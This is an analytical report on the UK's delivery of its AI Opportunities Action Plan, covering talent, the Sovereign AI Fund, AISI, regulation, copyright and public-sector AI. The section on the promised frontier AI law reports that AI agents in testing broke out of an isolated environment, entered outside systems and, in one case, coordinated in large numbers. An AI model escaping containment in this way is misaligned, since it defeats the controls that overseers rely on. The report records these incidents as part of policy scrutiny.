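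Ministers agreed to expand the Turing AI Fellowships, which fund established researchers. Clifford had asked for 15 new fellowships for specialists from other fields who wanted to learn AI, and 25 more to keep the programme at its current size. Highways Magazine reported that the 2025 Spending Review included money for new AI fellowships, but the January update contains no count of people appointed.

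### Recruiting from abroad

Clifford thought training would be too slow a way to get the very best researchers. He wanted the state to headhunt a small number of them as actively as a leading AI company would, because one recruit might found the next DeepMind or OpenAI.

The government set up a recruitment team with staff from companies including X and Google DeepMind. The team has helped AISI grow to over 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This is a success in public-sector hiring, but it does not show whether Britain is attracting talent from abroad, as Clifford wanted, because an engineer who moves to AISI from DeepMind's London office was already in the country.

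In January 2026, ministers also doubled the resources of the Global Talent Taskforce, which helps leading researchers and companies move to Britain, and told it to concentrate on AI first. They did not say how many AI researchers it had brought in. Lewis Silkin's *Autumn Budget 2025 the tech takeaways* (2025) reported that the separate £54 million Global Talent Fund would bring four leading researchers and their teams, but their fields were Alzheimer's disease and agricultural pests.

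Visas were another obstacle. The High Potential Individual visa lets recent graduates of listed foreign universities come to Britain without a job offer. When Clifford wrote, the list left out the Indian Institutes of Technology and, since 2020, Carnegie Mellon University, although both produce some of the world's best AI graduates. Ministers answered that these graduates could use other visas, but those generally require a sponsor, an approved business idea or an established reputation, which a promising recent graduate may not have.

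The government has since expanded the High Potential Individual route and the visas for founders and leading researchers, and has offered to refund some AI researchers' visa fees. The January update gives no arrival figures and mentions neither Carnegie Mellon nor the Indian institutes.

Keeping AI talent in Britain may matter as much as attracting it. Fewer than half of the country's top AI academics stay, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*, and many founders leave for the United States once their companies reach a certain size. Recommendation 50 is partly meant to give those founders a reason to stay.

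### The case for a state partner

Clifford argued for a state unit because he forecast that, if AI kept progressing at recent rates, it would be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029. He concluded that Britain needed its own frontier AI companies, and he did not expect private investors alone to fund a new one.

Clifford's two precedents from the 1960s were Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and Singapore's Economic Development Board. MITI steered and protected Japanese manufacturers until they could compete abroad, partly by controlling foreign currency and technology licences. The Singaporean board mostly attracted foreign multinationals with land, tax breaks and trained workers. Clifford wanted the British unit to do some of each, by creating or backing new British companies and making deals with firms already at the frontier.

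Both countries were catching up in industries where others had shown what worked, which is easier than overtaking the leaders of a fast-moving field. When MITI tried to lead the world in AI with its Fifth Generation computer project of 1982, it produced useful research but had little commercial success. Britain also lacks MITI's power to keep foreign competitors out.

The unit, which Clifford called UK Sovereign AI, would provide companies with money, sites for data centres, access to computing power and valuable public data. It would also help them recruit from abroad and work with the security services. In return, Britain would get "economic upside", presumably through shares in the companies, and influence over how they governed frontier AI. Clifford did not explain how Britain would get this influence. A small shareholder cannot normally tell a company how to test or release a model,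 so the unit would have to write that power into its deals.

The government's first response was more cautious. It promised a "new function" to support national champions through Growth Zones, datasets, relocation of talent and links to the security community. The list did not include direct investment, which Clifford had put first, although ministers did not rule it out.

### The Sovereign AI Fund

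The unit began with small projects. It allocated public computing time to researchers, including a University of Cambridge team modelling materials, paid for OpenBind's dataset, and expanded a fellowship run by ARIA and the investment firm Pillar VC. Shortly before the November 2025 Budget, ministers named the venture capitalist James Wise as the unit's chair, with almost £500 million in funding, BusinessCloud reported.

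Its next phase began on 16 April 2026, when Kendall launched the Sovereign AI Fund at Wayve, a driverless-car company in London. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (Kendall, 2026), she praised Wayve as a world leader and listed Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis among its supporters. All three are foreign, so her example shows how much a British champion may depend on overseas money.

By then direct investment was central to the offer. The Sovereign AI Fund advertises investments of £1 million to £10 million on "market terms", fast-tracked visas, and up to one million GPU hours, enough to run 1,000 chips for about six weeks. That is generous for a start-up but small by frontier standards, since the 23,000 chips planned for Loughton would use that many hours in less than two days.

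Many start-ups want the computing time. In three months the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Founders find computing time hard to get, so ministers may gain more influence by offering it than by making a modest investment.

In July the fund bought shares in a fifth company, the chip designer OLIX, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. In September the Datatech Times' *UK Sovereign AI Unit backs eleven companies with £500m mandate* (2026) gave a total of eleven, which probably includes companies that received computing time but no investment.

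Two larger announcements followed in November. The fund joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, another chip designer (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). It also joined a $70 million round for Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for testing military AI. The state did not disclose how much it had invested in Agon (Wraight, *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*, 2026).

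The fund's usual limit of £10 million, or about $13.1 million at $1.31 to the pound, still gives an idea of how much it could own.

| Company | Valuation | Share that £10 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Agon | $450 million | About 2.9% |
| OLIX | Over $1 billion | Less than 1.3% |
| Fractile | Over £5 billion | Less than 0.2% |

These shares could still earn taxpayers a good return. If Fractile's value rose tenfold and it issued no new shares, a £10 million stake would be worth £100 million. But the stakes are too small to give the state much say in how the companies are run.

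The state also supports AI companies by buying from them. In August 2026 ministers opened a £100 million competition for British start-ups with ideas for improving public services, announced in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026).

### The 2026 sovereignty plan

In June 2026, Kendall announced a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, which SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* treats as the government's plan for AI sovereignty. Most of the money, £750 million, is for a new national AI supercomputer due to start running in 2030. It appears to be separate from the Edinburgh machine, which has the same budget but an earlier start date. Government Technology's *£1.1 billion to back chip firms* lists a further £120 million for hardware innovation and £45 million for skills.

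The government committed to spend £400 million of the supercomputer money on specialist chips. Computer Weekly reported that £150 million would go on chips for running trained models and £250 million on more specialised designs as they matured. Starmer presented this as an opportunity for British start-ups. Clifford had suggested this kind of "advanced market commitment", in which the state promises to buy a product before it is ready. A young chip company can show such an order to investors, and an order worth tens of millions could help it more than a £10 million investment. The government risks ending up with worse chips than it could have bought abroad.

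The government also said the global AI chip market could reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s. A 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue, according to its *A decisive shift to power British AI*, but this calculation does not show that a 5% share is likely.

Worries about dependence on foreign suppliers were growing. Days before the announcement, the Commons science committee had warned that the state's reliance on a few large technology companies was an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026). An American decision then cut British firms off from a frontier model made by Anthropic, which disputed the reasons for the decision. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* called this "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". Bristol hosts Isambard-AI, so it has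 an interest in more public spending on compute, but the episode did show that the risk of depending on foreign suppliers was real.

In July the committee warned in a second report that Britain could lose access to key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The MPs wanted an overall plan for sovereignty in technology, which suggests that the hardware plan had not satisfied them. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, they did not ask Britain to build everything itself.

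Burnham's government then increased the fund. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £60 million on 24 October, and Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported the same figure on Budget day. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026) put the increase at £140 million and said the fund would expand into "Physical and Industrial AI". Neither department explained the difference, so the fund's total is about £560 million or £640 million.

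### Whether the money can buy a stake

Neither total is large for a country that wants a share of frontier AI. Fractile raised about as much in one round as the fund had at its launch. British AI start-ups raised £6 billion of venture capital in 2025, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*, so the original £500 million, spread over several years, equals about a month of private investment. Canada has taken a more concentrated approach. Its C$1.6 billion stake in one model developer, Cohere, reported in Disrupts' *Cohere's C$7bn Series E puts sovereign AI capital on the map*, is larger than Britain's entire fund.

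Fractile's success with private investors also complicates Clifford's argument that the market would be unwilling to fund a challenger without help. Alphabet's investment arm CapitalG and several venture firms joined the round. Companies that can raise this much privately may have less need of state support. Clifford's argument is stronger for developers of large general models, which need far more computing power before they can earn anything.

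Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the investment in Fractile by saying that British scientific ideas had too often created wealth in other countries. If AI was to serve the public, he said, "Britain needs to build more of the technology that powers it." Chips are a plausible place to try, because a company that made an essential component could give Britain some bargaining power over foreign AI developers, even if Britain had no frontier model of its own. But that depends on the company staying British, and a state holding of less than 1% cannot prevent a sale. Ministers can already block foreign takeovers on national security grounds under a 2021 law, whether or not the state owns any shares.

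Tristan Shortland, chief technology officer of the IT company Infinity Group, objected to the wider plan, saying that "sovereignty doesn't automatically create capability". Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, who supports investment in domestic AI, argued that British computers and freely available models can keep services running if a supplier withdraws, but that the country will still be strategically dependent while foreign companies control the most capable models. The fund's investments in OLIX, Fractile and Agon do not change that, because none of the three is building a general model to replace one Britain might lose.

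## Regulation, public services and what the government agreed to

Recommendations 23 to 49 are mostly about the state's roles as regulator and customer, through which it can influence an AI company even with a stake of less than 1%. Clifford wanted clearer rules, regulators more willing to allow experiments, and a public sector that spread AI tools quickly once they had proved useful.

### AISI and the promised frontier AI law

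In recommendation 23, Clifford asked ministers to keep funding AISI and to decide quickly how to regulate frontier models. He wrote that any regulation should preserve the trust AISI had built with developers. AISI has no legal right to examine a model, so it depends on companies to grant access voluntarily, and a poorly designed law could make them less willing.

Ministers went further than Clifford had asked. In the government response, they renewed Kyle's promises to legislate on the most powerful models and to put AISI on a statutory footing, and they committed to consulting on the law in spring 2025.

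AISI received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, and by January 2026 it had tested 30 frontier models. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million. The government has not legislated, even after a series of accidents that seemed to strengthen the case for doing so.

Narayan, the AI minister, described the accidents to Parliament on 7 September 2026 in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). They involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. During tests and development work over the summer, agents had broken out of an isolated environment and entered outside systems. In one case, hundreds of them had coordinated over several days. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported incidents.

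Narayan said that existing security practices and proper monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. That could support making those practices compulsory, but he did not mention a frontier AI law or a statutory footing for AISI. He pointed instead to £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and a government team to respond to incidents involving agents.

Over the following weeks ministers declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that they were exploring narrower measures on national security. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was considering the "full range of potential interventions". In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain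 in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, attributed the delay to disagreement in government about how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

The most concrete proposal was to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses under the bill and the wider cyber rules. This would be useful, but the bill mainly aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, whereas the promised law was meant for companies that build frontier models.

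The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a new power to make regulations about AI, particularly illegal AI-generated content (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*). Ministers had not used it by mid-October.

### Did the plan neglect safety?

Only two of the 50 recommendations, 23 and 29, deal mainly with making AI systems safe. Clifford justified them partly on economic grounds, arguing that sound regulation and testing help AI spread because clear rules encourage firms to invest and people use systems they trust. Kyle made a similar argument in *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), telling MPs that none of the plan's benefits were possible without mitigating the risks.

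Clifford also had a procedural defence, since Kyle had excluded safety from Clifford's brief and promised to deal with it in a separate law. That division was reasonable in January 2025 but became much harder to defend as the law failed to appear. About 18 months after the election, a Liberal Democrat peer complained, in a debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, that ministers had produced neither the promised consultation nor a draft bill.

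In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out the consequences in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee agreed with Clifford that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, but it found ten gaps in the safety framework. The government has no statutory power to access models, developers have no general duty to report incidents, and nobody has adequate powers to stop a dangerous release. Because cooperation is voluntary, a developer that disagrees with AISI about whether a model is safe does not have to act.

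The committee acknowledged that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese firms beyond Britain's legal reach. This is the best reason for Burnham to seek an international agreement as well. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four principles he proposed on 30 November: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He hoped to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

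He read from a letter he had just received from AISI at a parliamentary hearing, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI's experts believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Yet Burnham asked companies to cooperate with AISI and did not announce a law to compel them. An agreement among G20 governments would take time, and Britain would probably still need legislation to enforce it at home.

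### Regulators and sandbox licences

Britain has no single AI regulator. For example, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority deals with AI in banking. Clifford wanted to keep this arrangement but worried that regulators had too little incentive to encourage new products. A regulator that approves a harmful product may face a public inquiry, while few people notice if it delays a good one.

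Recommendation 28 would require every regulator to publish a report each year on how it had enabled growth through AI, including how long it took to issue guidance and decide on licences, and what resources it gave to AI. These measures would expose needless delay. But a regulator could also improve its figures by checking applications less carefully, and Clifford did not propose a matching measure of harm.

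If reporting failed to change regulators' behaviour, Clifford wanted ministers to consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could issue pilot sandbox licences. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. His licences would go further by overriding the rules of individual sectors, and the central body would take on liability for the risks.

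Suppose a start-up has an AI system that adjusts patients' medication, and current rules require a doctor to approve every change. A sandbox licence could let a few clinics use it without that approval. If it harmed a patient, the state would be liable. This would help small firms that could not take on the legal risk, but it would also give them less reason to be careful, and taxpayers could have to pay the compensation. Clifford suggested starting with small pilots of specific uses.

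Ministers did not address the central body in their response to recommendation 28. They later proposed something similar, the AI Growth Lab, an economy-wide sandbox for products that existing regulation holds back. According to the January 2026 progress update, they had so far only issued a call for evidence. Individual regulators were already running narrower schemes, such as the medicines regulator's AI Airlock and a Financial Conduct Authority sandbox that offers firms data and technical help from Nvidia.

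A lab that could set aside rules made by Parliament would probably need a new law. In July 2026 a minister in the Lords answered a question about AI legislation by promising a "regulation for growth Bill", which might be a suitable place for such powers.

Clifford also wanted regulators to have enough money to understand AI. In the January update, ministers listed a £3.6 million AI Capability Fund and an £8.9 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund. The two funds cover work across many regulators and together equal about a twentieth of AISI's £240 million.

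Recommendation 29 was to support AI assurance, meaning independent checks on whether a system works as its maker claims. The government published a plan for this in September 2025, announced in *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (UK Parliament, 2025), and set up an £11 million fund for new testing methods. A hospital buying an AI diagnostic tool cannot easily test it alone, so a good assurance industry could make adoption faster and safer.

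### The copyright dispute

Text and data mining means copying works in bulk so that software can analyse them, which includes training AI models. When Clifford wrote, British law allowed this without the owner's permission only for non-commercial research. The European Union also allowed commercial mining unless the owner had expressly reserved the right, often called an opt-out. Recommendation 24 was to make the British regime "at least as competitive" as the EU's.

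In one short paragraph on copyright, Clifford said that uncertainty was holding back both AI and the creative industries, and that the EU had found a way to support developers while leaving rights holders in control. But the main dispute was over whether an opt-out like the EU's really gives rights holders control.

Writers, musicians and other rights holders object that an opt-out reverses the normal copyright rule that anyone who wants to copy a work must first get permission. A songwriter may be able to put a notice on her own website but not on every copy of her song elsewhere. She also cannot easily find out whether a developer has ignored the notice, and opting out does not remove her work from a model already trained on it.

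Developers reply that they cannot negotiate separately over the millions of works a large model needs. They can also train in a country with looser rules and then sell the model in Britain. If they do, British artists may earn nothing and Britain loses the investment. The second argument is stronger, but copyright is only one influence on where companies train. Better copyright rules will not persuade a developer to build in Essex if it cannot get an electricity connection there.

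Ministers had opened a consultation on copyright and AI in December 2024, a few weeks before they published the plan. Their preferred option was an opt-out with more transparency from developers. They responded to recommendation 24 by referring to this consultation. In the Lords, Kidron then led a campaign to make developers disclose the works they used. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025 without that duty, but required ministers to report on copyright and AI within nine months.

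By March 2026, 14 months after Clifford wrote that uncertainty over the text and data mining rules had "gone on too long", the government was further from adopting his solution than when he proposed it. The January 2026 update contains nothing on reforming the rules, and in their March report ministers said they no longer had a preferred option.

### Scan, Pilot, Scale

Clifford's method for the public sector has three stages. Officials first look for tasks that AI could help with and keep track of what new systems can do. They then build or buy a small version, test it properly and publish the results. Finally, they spread successful tools to other organisations, using central funding so that each council or hospital trust does not have to start again.

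Government technologists have taken this approach with Minute, an AI tool that writes up meetings. By January 2026 it was supporting 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities. The local government ministry was developing it into a service for every council.

Ministers said that Minute reduced the hours needed to summarise meetings, but they gave no figure in the update. If it saved 1,000 officials an hour a week each, that would equal the work of about 27 full-time staff, so most of the benefit would depend on wider use. A useful trial would also count the time officials spend correcting the summaries, because a mistake in the record of, say, a child protection meeting could be serious.

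Extract, a tool that turns planning documents into data, was due to reach all councils by spring 2026. Ministers expected it to free up "thousands of hours" but did not say over what period. They were also paying for a second tool to help decide planning applications, and aimed to halve the time taken on the simplest ones. Regional trials of the second tool were due by May 2026 and national use in 2027.

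The largest figures come from the NHS, where AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. However, the tools came through the AI Diagnostic Fund, which Clifford had already cited as a success, so the plan deserves only limited credit. We also cannot tell from the number of scans how many cancers doctors found earlier or how many false alarms they had to investigate.

Many of Clifford's other proposals concern procurement. He wanted the state to fund small pilots quickly, with heavier checks only as a project grew, and to pay start-ups for each competition round they got through. This would help young companies that cannot afford months of unpaid bidding. By January 2026 ministers had developed "AI Accelerator Tenders", meant to produce tools for regional use within six months, and a single point of contact for prospective suppliers.

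Only three recommendations, 47 to 49, are mainly about adoption by private firms, although Clifford's £400 billion estimate was for AI in workplaces generally. The government appointed eight AI champions for sectors such as finance and life sciences, and expanded BridgeAI, a programme of advice and funding. The government expects the programme to support "thousands of businesses" before the next election, but Britain has well over a million businesses with employees, so most will have to adopt AI without BridgeAI's help.

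### What ministers meant by "agree"

Starmer promised to take forward every recommendation, but his ministers did not fully agree to three of them. They partially agreed to recommendation 13, on British media data, and recommendation 21, on visas for graduates. They answered recommendation 24 only with the copyright consultation.

Even the 47 marked "agree" need careful reading, because ministers sometimes agreed to a weaker version of what Clifford had proposed.

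| Recommendation | Clifford's proposal | Ministers' commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 10-year investment commitment for compute | A 10-year roadmap |
| 28 | Require all regulators to report on AI | Request reports from regulators with significant AI activity |
| 36 | Pay AI staff at least 75% of private-sector rates | Build on existing work to hire AI talent |
| 39 | A centrally funded service to spread successful pilots | Scope the development of a service |
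| 42 | Mandate shared standards and reusable code | Use them "whenever appropriate" |

The change to recommendation 36 could matter a great deal. Under Clifford's benchmark, an engineer who could earn £120,000 in industry would get at least £90,000 in government. Ministers marked the recommendation "agree" but left out the benchmark, without rejecting it or explaining why they could not afford it.

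In twelve cases, including all six on the National Data Library, the government promised little more than to explore or scope an idea. Departments had not yet agreed their budgets for the 2025 Spending Review, which explains some of this caution. But "agree in principle, subject to funding" would have described many of its answers better.

### The claim that 38 actions were met

In the January 2026 update, Kendall wrote that the government had "met 38 of the 50 actions". The document's introduction makes the more modest claim that the government had "met our commitments against" 38 of them. This wording suggests that officials judged progress against what ministers had promised, which was sometimes less than what Clifford had recommended.

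Under that test, the government could meet its commitment on a recommendation by scoping an idea, even if it then took no further action. The update does not define "met" or list the 12 remaining actions. It refers readers to a public dashboard for details.

The deadlines in the government response make the total even harder to interpret. Eight recommendations, including the twentyfold expansion of public compute, were not due for completion until after January 2026. Achieving the results Clifford wanted on 38 of the other 42 would have been an excellent first year, but for 13 recommendations, mostly on public services, ministers had set a date only for an update on progress.

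Whether the government has met the recommendation on Growth Zones depends on the test used. The government had designated five zones, which is enough to meet a recommendation to "establish" them, but it had not yet reported a working data centre in any of them.

The government has a weaker claim to have delivered Recommendation 23. It had increased AISI's funding, as Clifford asked, and AISI was testing more models. But ministers had also promised to consult on a frontier AI law in spring 2025, and they had not done so. If they counted this recommendation among the 38, they did so because of the funding and disregarded the missed consultation. The business committee's report ten months later was about safety rather than delivery of the plan, but it confirmed that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.
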